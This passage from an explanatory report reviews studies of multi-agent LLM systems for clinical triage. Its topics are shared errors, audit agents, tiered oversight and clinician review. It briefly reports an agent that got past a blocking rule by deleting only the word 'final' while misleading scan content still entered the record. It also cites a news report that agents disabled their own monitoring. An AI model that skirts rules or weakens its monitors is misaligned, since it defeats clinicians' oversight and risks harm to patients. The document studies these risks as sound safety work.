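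More agents do not solve the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

variance = (p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In a panel of N agents, p is each agent's chance of being right, and ρ is the average correlation between one agent being right and another being right. As the panel grows, the variance of the share of agents that are right shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if ρ stays above zero. The panel has the same variance as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a ρ of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 30 agents to only 1.9.

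*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a formula for the accuracy of a panel with unlimited agents whose errors partly depend on a shared factor, such as how misleading a case is. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half of the variation, the formula gives about 88%, slightly below the accuracy of three such agents with independent errors.

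### Why agents share errors

Copies of one model have the same training, so they share the same misconceptions. Agents in a hospital also tend to read the same record, and information missing from it is unavailable to all of them, whatever models they run on. One agent's mistake can also spread when agents discuss a case, because they read one another's answers. Giving them different roles only partly helps, since role differences can fade during discussion, as they did among the clinic-scheduling agents.

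*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how independent small models' answers are when they make rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.08 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65. The random variation between one model's answers was independent, as voting theory requires, but it was small compared with the model's usual error on each question, which all of its answers shared.

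Models also share errors when they choose from fixed options, as an agent does when it picks a triage level. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A hospital that might not know in advance which model is best could test them on records of its own past patients.

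Mixing different models, prompts or tools helps. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. But the gains from choosing models for their diversity can be small. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels of models chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

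Shared errors also affect how many agents' votes a hospital should require before treating a patient as critical. Missing a critical patient is usually worse than a false alarm, so a department might require only one vote out of three. If the agents err independently and each is right 80% of the time for both critical and non-critical patients, this rule would miss 8 in 1,000 critical patients and wrongly flag 49% of the others. If the agents made identical errors, it would miss 200 in 1,000. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes how to set the threshold from measured error patterns instead of assuming independence. Its model, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks, predicted losses on cases not used in the calibration.

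### Errors in a chain

According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies use a pipeline, 36% use an orchestrator, and 9% use voting. If a pipeline has five steps that are each 95% reliable and fail independently, all five succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Each step would have to be about 99% reliable for the whole pipeline to reach 95%.

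Correlated errors have the opposite effect in a chain. If all five steps failed on the same patients, the chain would succeed for 95% of patients, compared with 75% if the failures never overlapped. Running every step on one model may therefore do less damage in a chain than in a panel, although the failures would fall on the same patients, probably the difficult ones.

The 77% figure also assumes that later agents never repair an error. If they corrected half of the mistakes at every step, the chain would succeed about 88% of the time. Some repair does seem to happen. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a non-clinical study, measured hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the source does not support. Passing text through a chain of agents instead of using a single agent lowered the hallucination score from 0.417 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.792 to 0.769,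 so the chain seems to have lost a little true information along with the invented material. Losing a true fact in a patient handover, such as a drug allergy, can be as dangerous as adding a false one.

### How MedAgentAudit counted failures

Accuracy figures cannot show how a team of agents reached a wrong answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the agents' discussions, using a method they call MedAgentAudit.

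The study tested six published medical systems on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets contain text questions drawn from medical licensing exams, research abstracts and harder specialist exams. The other three contain questions about pathology images and radiology scans. Each system ran on four models for text and four for images, all from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every agent in a team used the same model. The 14,400 cases are therefore 600 questions, each answered by 24 combinations of system and model. None involved a triage queue, a shortage of beds or a patient whose condition changed while waiting.

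The researchers had GPT-5.2 label the failures in 720 discussions, and two clinical experts consolidated the labels into ten types. An audit agent running on Gemini 3 Flash then read the discussions at fixed steps and marked whether each type of failure was present, without intervening. The next section covers the agent's accuracy.

| Failure | What the audit agent looked for | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
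| Unsupported observation | An agent misreads the text or image, for example by reporting a lesion that is not there | 16.63% |
| Neglected input | An agent answers without properly using the image or text that the question depends on | 4.59% |
| Wrong specialists | The team lacks the specialty that the case needs | 22.71% of role assignments |
| No specialist reasoning | An agent gives generic medical reasoning despite its specialist role | 42.73% |
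| Repetition of initial views | An agent restates earlier conclusions without adding or correcting anything | 98.42% |
| Unresolved conflict | Agents make incompatible claims and carry on without settling them | 9.33% |
| Suppression of a correct minority | An agent had the right answer, but the team keeps the wrong majority answer | 5.11% |
| Authority bias | The agent combining the answers trusts a claim because of its source or style, without checking it | 28.76% |
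| Neglected contradiction | Agents agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, and the summary ignores this | 5.48% |
| Self-contradiction | The combined answer changes between rounds although the evidence has not | 18.53% of 545 multi-round cases |

Most of these figures count a case once if the failure appears at any audited step, so longer discussions have more chances to fail. The 98.42% for repetition is especially easy to misread, because it drops to 86.89% when counted step by step, and an agent that restates a correct diagnosis does no direct harm. But a clinician who sees three agents still agreeing after two rounds should not assume that any of them has re-examined the evidence.

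The figure for suppressed minorities, by contrast, understates how often a correct dissenter lost. This failure can occur only when some agent has the right answer and the majority does not, but the 5.11% is a share of all audited cases, including those in which every agent agreed from the start. In one case, an agent acting as a radiologist correctly saw enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), while agents acting as a cardiologist and an internist called them normal. The agent combining the answers noted that imaging expertise was relevant but still followed the majority.

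Authority bias varied greatly with the model and the task. On text questions, it affected 3.09% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34.04% with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On images, it affected 22.64% of cases with GPT-5.2. These rates exclude one system that counts votes directly, because it has no written synthesis to inspect.

Authority bias was also more common in later rounds. It appeared in 35.30% of first-round syntheses (1,695 of 4,802), 63.23% of second-round ones and 68.75% of third-round ones (66 of 96). Zhu and colleagues describe this as a bias that strengthens as synthesis continues, but the rounds contain very different groups of cases. Most discussions ended as soon as the agents agreed, and the few cases that reached a third round were probably harder, so the rise does not prove that bias grew within a given discussion. The mix of text and images does not explain the rise, since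 the rate increased from 12% to 46% for text and from 59% to 92% for images.

Teamwork did not reliably improve the answers. Across 144 combinations of system, model and dataset, the team beat the same model working alone in 57, tied in 17 and lost in 70. Many of the differences were only a few questions out of 100 and could easily be due to chance. The panels of triage agents described earlier also did worse than the single model they were built from.

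### From a misread label to a unanimous wrong answer

One of the published cases shows how an early misreading can persist through a discussion. The agents had to decide whether a pathology image showed the petrous portion of the temporal bone, the dense part of the skull around the inner ear, and the correct answer was yes. They used the multi-agent conversation framework mentioned earlier and ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images.

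In the first round, one agent answered yes, but it described a white rectangular specimen label in the picture as a surgical clamp. It had mistaken a post-mortem specimen for an operation in progress. None of the other agents corrected the description, and the discussion continued as if the picture showed surgery. The team eventually agreed unanimously on no.

A check of that agent's first answer would have missed the error, because the answer was right and only the description was false. An intake agent in triage could similarly add a false detail to its summary while the patient's triage level still looked reasonable. The detail might do harm only later, when another agent used it to plan treatment or choose who gets a bed.

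Discussion can also correct an error. Another question was whether a study had found that it was harder to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe in a helicopter. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash first said no, because the difference in success rates was not statistically significant. On review, it noted evidence from the study that its first answer had left out. The study covered only 30 attempts, and two tubes had gone into the oesophagus, which leads to the stomach. The agent then changed its answer to yes, which was correct.

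### Why dividing separate tasks can help

In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, gave AI systems batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting facts from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool, then collected the answers.

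| | 5 tasks at once | 80 tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | 90.6% correct | 65.3% correct |
| Single agent | 73.1% correct | 16.6% correct |

These are averages over four older models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B. The team's accuracy fell much less than the single agent's, but it stayed nearly constant only with the best model. With GPT-4.1-mini, the team stayed between 91.4% and 96% at every batch size, while the single agent fell from 96% to 33.9%.

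Klang and colleagues attribute the difference to short, separate prompts. Each worker received only the information it needed for one task, whereas the single agent had to find the relevant details among up to 80 unrelated requests. Separate prompts also keep mistakes from spreading, because a wrong dose for one patient does not enter the prompt for the next. When several agents discuss one judgment, they usually start with the same evidence, so another agent adds more text to read but no new facts about the patient, and one agent's error can change the others' answers.

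The workers never debated or voted, so the study supports dividing work among agents but is not evidence that discussion helps. Software that called one agent 80 times, with a single task each time, might do just as well, but the researchers did not test that. For triage, the finding suggests handling each patient in a separate call. Allocation is harder to divide this way because a worker that sees only one patient cannot decide which of two patients should get the last bed.

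The team used much less computation on large batches. With GPT-4.1-mini and 80 tasks, it used about 60,000 tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), compared with 3.9 million for the single agent, and finished in about a third of the time. With five tasks, however, the team took about three times as long as the single agent, so a quiet department might gain little.

The team's average of 65.3% at full load would be far too low for drug doses. Current models handle long prompts better than these four did, which would probably narrow the gap between the two designs. Some of the single agent's larger batches returned no usable answer. Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, says the researchers next plan to test such systems in clinical settings with real-time patient data.

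### When adding agents helps

Tests outside medicine also suggest that teams of agents do best when the work divides naturally. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget, in 260 combinations of task, model and design. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

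In financial analysis, adding an orchestrator and specialists raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the agents could examine different sources at the same time. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while every kind of team succeeded only 17.0% to 34.6% of the time. To make an object in the game, an agent must look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it, in that order. A team might assign one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. The messages between them used up computation that the single agent spent on the task.

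The ESI's four questions look more like the crafting task than the financial one, because each answer determines whether to ask the next. Splitting them among agents would probably add messages without adding information. A large emergency case is easier to divide, since one agent could check for interactions between the patient's medicines while another searched for a free scanner.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold does not fit the results on medical questions in MedAgentAudit well. All six teams beat the single model in three comparisons where it scored 61%, 66% and 69%. In the two comparisons where the single model scored below 45%, the teams won only 3 of 12 pairings. The statistical model behind the threshold explained about 37% of the variation in results, so a hospital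 should not treat 45% as a rule.

In the same paper, teams whose agents worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures. They are easy to mistake for the increase in the share of tasks that failed, which rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

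*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the accuracy of teams built on one model can rise at first and then fall as agents are added. On logical reasoning, accuracy fell by 27.45% for Llama-3.1-70B as the team grew from one agent to eight. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents contribute independent evidence. A hospital could run this pilot on a sample of past cases before paying for a large team.

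### Invented facts in clinical teams

In clinical tests, the gains from agents have often been modest. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* found that on text-only tests, agent systems beat the best ordinary language models by 0.5 to 8.9 percentage points, but the differences were not statistically significant. One system, OpenManus, used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the Llama 4 model it ran on, and hallucinations persisted.

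*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested a structured multi-agent system for acute ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. The system had an average hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a language model alone. It also omitted needed information less often, at 24.5% compared with 38.5%. The results cover six models. This is evidence that passing work between agents does not always make errors worse, though clinicians would still have a lot to check with a hallucination rate of about one in five.

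Such gains may not come entirely from using a team of agents. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested systems on written cases in which a headache might be a sign of a dangerous condition. With every model, teams given clinical guidelines performed best. Teams given simple questions and no guidelines did not always outperform a single model that had the guidelines. Guidelines made a similar difference in the telephone triage study.

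Access to the source should help an agent catch invented facts, but only if the agent checks it. In the teams compared in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), the final agent receives the original question and source document as well as the other agents' answers. The authority bias found by Zhu and colleagues suggests that a final agent may still trust those answers without checking them against the source. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that single agents hallucinated in 8–15% of outputs, and that checking by other agents, combined with retrieval of source material, reduced this rate to near zero. Those experiments used synthetic or curated cases. They also combined the two methods, so the result does not show how much the extra agents contributed.

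## Checking agents with other agents

Because one agent's mistake can pass through a whole team, developers add automated checks before a decision reaches the patient. Suppose a triage agent assigns level 3 to the patient with the swollen leg, despite an oxygen saturation of 91%. A fixed rule, which ordinary software runs on every case, would stop the decision because the reading is below 92%. An audit agent, which checks other agents' work for errors, would compare the finished assessment with the record and might also flag the low reading. In a tiered system, the first agent might suspect a clot in the lungs and escalate the case to a specialist agent before the team settled on a level.

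Each check has its own weakness. Rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated. An audit agent can miss errors and raise false alarms, and a tiered system depends on the first agent recognizing when to escalate.

### Rules that must run

Fixed rules are attractive mainly because no agent can decide to skip them. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant that applies its rules before a language model writes anything. For example, a message that mentions breast pain and then fever triggers advice to get care the same day. Since a woman might describe the same infection in other words, the software also measures how close her message is in meaning to a bank of known symptoms. The thresholds depend on whether the message concerns pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn.

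Rules can also take over the decision itself. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that the nonprofit Noora Health helped build. Originally, a language model checked each message against a list of danger signs and decided whether it was an emergency. In the new version, the model only extracts the symptoms and the patient's circumstances, and fixed rules decide. The share of emergencies caught rose from 56.5% to 81.0%, mostly because of the rules, but the new version still missed nearly one in five. When the system makes a mistake, clinicians can see whether the model misread a symptom or a rule was missing, and they have added 48 rules since deployment.

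Rules and language models seem to work best together, because they miss different things. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of clinical agents' work. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together should catch about 96%:

1 − (0.29 × 0.13) ≈ 0.96

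So the rules and the judges behaved almost like independent checks, which panels of similar models rarely do. But a system that acts on a warning from either check also responds to the false alarms of both.

The same study shows why checking only the final answer is not enough. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the planted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. In 9 of 587 accepted runs with no planted fault, the agent had also correctly ordered nothing without looking up the test result that would justify that choice. A triage agent that assigns the right level without reading the oxygen measurement has made the same mistake, which could harm the next patient.

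How a checker handles uncertain cases also affects how many errors it catches. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system with a verification agent. Its fixed checks caught all 12 planted errors and raised no alarms on 12 clean reports. A language model then judged whether guideline passages supported the claims in a report. It accepted all 20 supported claims and rejected 16 of 20 unsupported ones. In three of the four misses, the model had answered "uncertain", which the software treated as a pass. Flagging every "uncertain" answer would have caught 19 of the 20, perhaps with some false alarms. These were small tests on invented cases, but any such system has to either pass or flag doubtful cases.

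An agent can also satisfy a rule without fixing the problem behind it. In one case from *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), an agent wrote that a clot in the lungs was "definitely absent" and presented this as a final report, citing a scan from another institution. A fixed rule blocked the entry for a formal reason. The agent then removed only the claim that the report was final, so misleading content from the older scan still went into the record, even though the setup included a language-model checker as well as the rules.

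### How many flags would be right

Zhu and colleagues tested the audit agent from MedAgentAudit on 40 items for each of the ten failure types, and three clinical experts judged each item. Measured against the experts' majority vote, the auditor flagged an average of 96.5% of real failures (sensitivity 0.965) and wrongly flagged an average of 19.2% of items without a failure (specificity 0.808).

Most cases in a hospital might contain no failure. If 50 of 1,000 cases contained one, then at those rates the auditor would catch about 48 of them (0.965 × 50) and wrongly flag about 182 of the other 950 (0.192 × 950). Only about one flag in five would be right. If a clinician spent two minutes on each flag, reviewing the false ones would take about six hours.

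| Share of cases with a failure | Failures caught, per 1,000 cases | False flags, per 1,000 cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 of 10 | 190 | 5% |
| 5% | 48 of 50 | 182 | 21% |
| 20% | 193 of 200 | 154 | 56% |

For half of the flags to be right when 5% of cases contain a failure, specificity would have to be about 0.95.

The calculation assumes the published rates are accurate, which is doubtful because of how the researchers chose their test items. They chose 200 items that the auditor had flagged and 200 that it had not. If the auditor flags far fewer than half of cases in ordinary use, this selection overstates its sensitivity and understates its specificity.

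The raw counts allow a different estimate. The experts confirmed 152 of the 200 flags, or 76%, and found six failures among the 200 unflagged items, or 3%. Suppose those proportions held in a hospital where the auditor flagged 50 of 1,000 cases. Then 38 flags would be right, a much better rate than one in five. But the auditor would miss about 28 failures among the 950 unflagged cases and catch only 57% of all failures. The first estimate suggests too many false flags, while this one suggests too many missed failures. A hospital could find out which problem it had by asking clinicians to review a random sample of its own cases, including unflagged ones.

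Accuracy also varied with the type of failure. The auditor was best at noticing that a team lacked the right specialty, with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.952. For unsupported observations, sensitivity was 0.867 and specificity was 0.720, which is worrying because one misreading can spread far through a team. The experts often disagreed on some types of failure, especially on whether a summary had ignored a contradiction, so part of the auditor's apparent error may reflect uncertainty in the standard it was judged against.

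### One bed decision split among nine agents

Auditors also need time to review the work. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulates a disaster in which patients arrive over time and need scarce hospital beds. Each patient has a twin with the same severity and story who differs in one irrelevant trait: nationality, religion, body type or a proxy for social background, such as phone brand. A pair counts as biased if the twins' outcomes differ.

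In the control condition, a single call to a language model assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the multi-agent condition, four agents assessed severity, three allocated beds and two audited the allocations. Both conditions used the same generated cases and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

Arslan varied three kinds of pressure. Arrivals were steady or rising, the hospital had five or eight beds that freed up slowly, and the auditors could make one review per time step or as many as they needed. Arslan ran each combination 12 times in each condition, giving 192 runs and 2,304 pairs of patients.

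Splitting the decision did not measurably change how often bias occurred. The single agent treated the two members of a pair differently in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%), and the team did so in 70 of 1,152 (6.1%). The difference of 0.8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.8, so the team could have been slightly better or slightly worse.

Some of those differences might be random variation rather than bias. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so even two identical patients might sometimes have different outcomes. The simulation had no fully identical pairs, which would have shown how often that happens.

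Splitting the work among agents had a clearer benefit for detection. When the single agent audited its own decisions, it flagged well under 1% of them under each of five policies, which covered discrimination, invented facts, misuse of beds, private data and traceability. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. More flags are not necessarily better, and Arslan does not report what share of them were false. An auditor that flags 62% of decisions would leave clinicians to review most of them.

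Even separate auditors missed 30% of the team's biased outcomes, mostly when they had too little capacity. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Unlimited reviews | One review per step, in order of arrival | One review per step, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Caught | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (56.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |
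| Caught, as a share of those reviewed | 81.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |

With limited capacity, the auditors missed 14 biased pairs, 11 of which they never reviewed. Arslan had expected overloaded auditors to judge worse, as research on human auditors suggested, but found no sign of it. But 21 reviewed pairs are too few to reliably detect a moderate decline.

The last column comes from a follow-up that reran the same cases with a different queue, in which the auditors first reviewed decisions that denied a patient a bed or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected trait. This raised the share of biased pairs reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7% without adding review capacity (p = 0.028). The share caught also rose, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance (p = 0.092).

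If an agent gives one patient a bed because of bias about a trait it never mentions, nothing moves that decision to the front of a risk-based review queue. Auditors would have some chance of finding such cases if they also reviewed a few randomly chosen decisions.

### How Tiered Agentic Oversight works

An oversight system can reserve closer scrutiny for the cases that seem to need it instead of auditing every case. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system, TAO, with up to three tiers. One of their examples begins with a doctor who has prescribed the wrong drugs to a 21-year-old patient and asks for a short text message apologising. The patient has kidney failure, is on home dialysis and has a pacemaker.

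First, a recruiter agent reads the request and lists the experts it needs, in this case a pharmacist, a specialist in internal medicine and an expert in ethics or risk management. A router agent then assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 screens for obvious risks and has up to three agents. Tier 2 provides specialist review and has up to two, and tier 3 has a single agent for the hardest cases. The system makes all assignments at the start and recruits no more agents later, even if the case turns out to be harder than it looked.

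The case starts at the lowest tier. Each agent there gives a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasons and a yes-or-no recommendation on escalation. If the tier has several agents, they can discuss the case for up to three turns. A single recommendation to escalate triggers a request to the next tier, if the router put an agent there.

The higher tier can accept or refuse requests from the tier below. In the tests, tier 2 accepted 85.0% of requests from tier 1, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of requests from tier 2. A refused case goes back with feedback. A final agent then reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the decision. In the example, the pharmacist and the tier 2 agent both rated the risk as high and escalated, and the final rating was critical. The system advised the doctor to find out immediately which drugs were involved and what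 effects they had, and to report the error.

Unlike the tiered systems described earlier, which escalate when the first agent reports low confidence, TAO has no numerical threshold. Its agents can escalate a case because the stakes are high, even when they report high confidence. On average, they were more confident in the cases the system escalated to a human than in the others. This design reduces the danger that a confident mistake will go unchecked, but it doesn't help when an agent confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk.

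### What the tiers added

Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods on five safety benchmarks. Five of these methods used a single model, which might be given worked examples, explicit safety instructions or orders to play every role in turn. The others used teams, including a team of five agents that voted, another of five that debated, and MDAgents, which adjusts the size of the team to the case. The table gives results for four of the benchmarks using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

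| Benchmark | Task | Model alone | Best competing method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Red Teaming | Respond appropriately to risky medical requests | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choose the action that fits a stated ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resist harmful requests that combine text and images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

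TAO came first on all four, but some of its leads were small. SafetyBench had 200 questions, so a lead of 0.7 percentage points is between one and two questions. The largest lead was 8.2 points, on Red Teaming with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another language model graded the Red Teaming answers, so that result also depends on the grader's judgment.

The Medical Triage benchmark has 62 scenarios about allocating care. Each has a target principle, such as fairness or doing the most good, and the system must choose the action that matches it. The benchmark does not test whether a system can assign urgency levels. A lead of 4.9 points is about three scenarios. TAO's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to a peak of 68.6% with six, while voting levelled off at about 63%. But for each number of agents, the researchers reported the best of the arrangements they tried, which favours TAO.

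The fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, has 450 requests for unethical or harmful medical help. The paper describes lower scores as safer on its 1-to-5 scale, but treats higher scores as better in its results. TAO scored 4.85 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and debate scored 4.81, so the difference is tiny whichever direction is safer.

The confusion matters more for the tests that removed tiers, because those also used MedSafetyBench. If higher scores are better, removing any tier reduced safety, with the largest drop for tier 1 and the smallest for tier 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first tier is the most important. But removing tier 1 took away three agents and removing tier 3 only one, so the number of agents might explain part of the pattern.

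Other tests varied the tier structure. The full system scored over 3.2% better than versions that put every agent in the same tier. Putting the strongest model in tier 1 and weaker ones above it worked nearly as well as using the strongest model throughout, and more than 2% better than less favourable arrangements. The usual tiered design does the reverse, with a small, cheap agent assessing every patient first. Putting the strongest model first makes sense if the main danger is a mistake in a case that never leaves tier 1, because a strong model in a higher tier never receives that case. Still, these gains are small and are measured with the same ambiguous score.

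In a stress test, the researchers told some agents to rate risks as low and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as the number of such agents rose, but stayed above those of two other medical multi-agent systems, MDAgents and MedAgents.

Using Gemini 2.0 Flash on a sample case from Medical Triage, TAO took 22.7 seconds and cost about 0.3 US cents, while the model alone took 2.1 seconds and cost about a twentieth as much. The expense of the extra scrutiny is trivial, but the delay might matter for a patient who needs help immediately.

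Six doctors also evaluated TAO on 20 triage scenarios. Each doctor first made a decision alone, then saw TAO's recommendation and a chart of how the case had moved through the tiers. TAO was right on eight scenarios (40%), below the doctors' average of 51.8%. After the researchers added the doctors' feedback, TAO was right on 12 (60%). The feedback corrected four answers and did not make any correct answers wrong. If feedback were as likely to harm as to help, four changes would all be in the same direction about one time in eight, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that feedback helps.

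The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, with a reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. They agreed poorly on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how well the system had handled safety risks (−0.10). Such disagreement about what is safe makes it hard to validate a safety check.

### When the checker shares the error

An auditor agent is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose a triage agent makes 100 errors, and the auditor catches 80% of the errors it does not share and none of those it does. If they share no errors, 20 remain. If they share half, the auditor catches 40 of the other 50, and 60 remain.

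Using the same model for both jobs is an obvious cause of this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies tested models that are now old, but if the trend has continued, switching to a stronger auditor could improve its judgment and make it less independent.

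Comparing the answers of several models does not fully solve this, because the comparison works by detecting contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that models that share an internally consistent error may produce no contradictions. For example, if two models both wrongly treat a normal pulse as ruling out a clot in the lungs, their answers about the patient with the swollen leg will agree however the software words the question.

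MedAgentAudit's auditor ran on Gemini 3 Flash, as did a quarter of the team-and-dataset combinations it inspected. The published accuracy figures combine these with the rest, so readers cannot tell whether the auditor was more lenient towards its own model. In TAO's main tests, all the agents shared one model, so the overseers could share errors, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

HealthcareAgent, one of the medical multi-agent systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, has built-in supervisors that check for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. Its agents all use the same model, and together they scored below that model working alone in 18 of 24 comparisons, tied in one and scored higher in five. The supervisors did not make the answers more accurate, but they may have some value that these scores do not capture, because spotting an emergency or an ethical problem earns little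 credit on exam-style questions.

Sharing evidence can be as damaging as sharing a model. An auditor that reads only the intake agent's summary cannot notice what the summary leaves out, so it needs the patient's own words and the original measurements. MedAgentAudit checks for misread inputs this way, by comparing an agent's first analysis with the original question or image.

A hospital can therefore get more independence by combining different kinds of check than by adding copies of one. Fixed rules can test the measurements, a model from another developer can compare the summary with the original account, and clinicians can review a sample of unflagged cases.

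The checks also need protection from the agents they monitor. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In a triage system, the rules and the auditor could run under a separate account that the other agents have no permission to change, and ordinary software could hold each decision until both checks had finished.

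## Review by clinicians

Automated checks can hold back a doubtful decision, but a person usually has to settle it. How much protection a nurse or doctor adds depends on when they see the decision, how long they have to review it, and whether they would notice an error.

### Before, during or after

A hospital can have a clinician approve each recommendation before it takes effect, let the agents act while a clinician watches and can stop them, or have someone audit the decisions afterwards.

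| Form of review | What the clinician sees | Time to act | Errors the clinician can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | One recommendation, with the patient's data and the agents' reasons | As long as the patient can safely wait | Any error the clinician notices, but not the delay that the review itself causes |
| Supervision with power to stop | A live list of what the agents are doing, with alerts | Until the action becomes irreversible | Errors noticed before that point |
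| Audit afterwards | The full record, often including what happened to the patient | Days or weeks | Few for that patient, though staff can fix the fault for later ones |

In the earlier example, the triage agent placed the patient with the swollen leg at level 3 despite the low oxygen reading. A nurse who has to approve the level sees the reading beside it and can move the patient up to level 2 immediately. A supervising nurse could also correct the level at any time before the patient gets worse, but might see 40 names on a screen, where a level 3 patient doesn't stand out. An auditor who reads the record a week later knows how the case ended, but it is too late to help this patient.

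Some actions are harder to reverse than others. Staff can reorder a waiting list at any time, but taking back a bed is much harder once another patient is in it, and nobody can undo an injection. A hospital might therefore let agents reorder the queue under supervision but require approval before they assign the last intensive care bed.

### How much one reviewer can check

Having a clinician approve each recommendation gives the most protection in principle but takes the most staff time. If the agents make 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and each takes two minutes to review, the reviewer spends 400 of the shift's 480 minutes on approvals. That leaves 80 minutes for breaks, handovers, phone calls and any patients the reviewer sees in person. Any false flags from an audit agent would take up more of that time. A department with no spare nurse, as in many low-resource health systems,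 could not do this.

Recommendations also don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = u × t / (2 × (1 − u))

If each review takes 2 minutes and reviews take up 400 minutes of a 480-minute shift (83%), the average wait for a review is 5 minutes, even if the reviewer does nothing else and takes no breaks. If a busy period brings 15% more recommendations, reviews take up 96% of the reviewer's time and the average wait eventually reaches about 23 minutes. At 240 recommendations per shift, reviews fill the whole shift and the backlog tends to keep growing.

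A level 1 patient cannot wait even 5 minutes, so the most urgent cases would have to skip the queue. That works only if the agents have already recognised them as urgent.

Clinicians who review faster may miss information that the agents left out. At 30 seconds each, 200 reviews take 100 minutes, but 30 seconds may be only enough time to read the triage level and the reason given for it, not to open the record and check it.

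### Clinicians and an agent on the same readings

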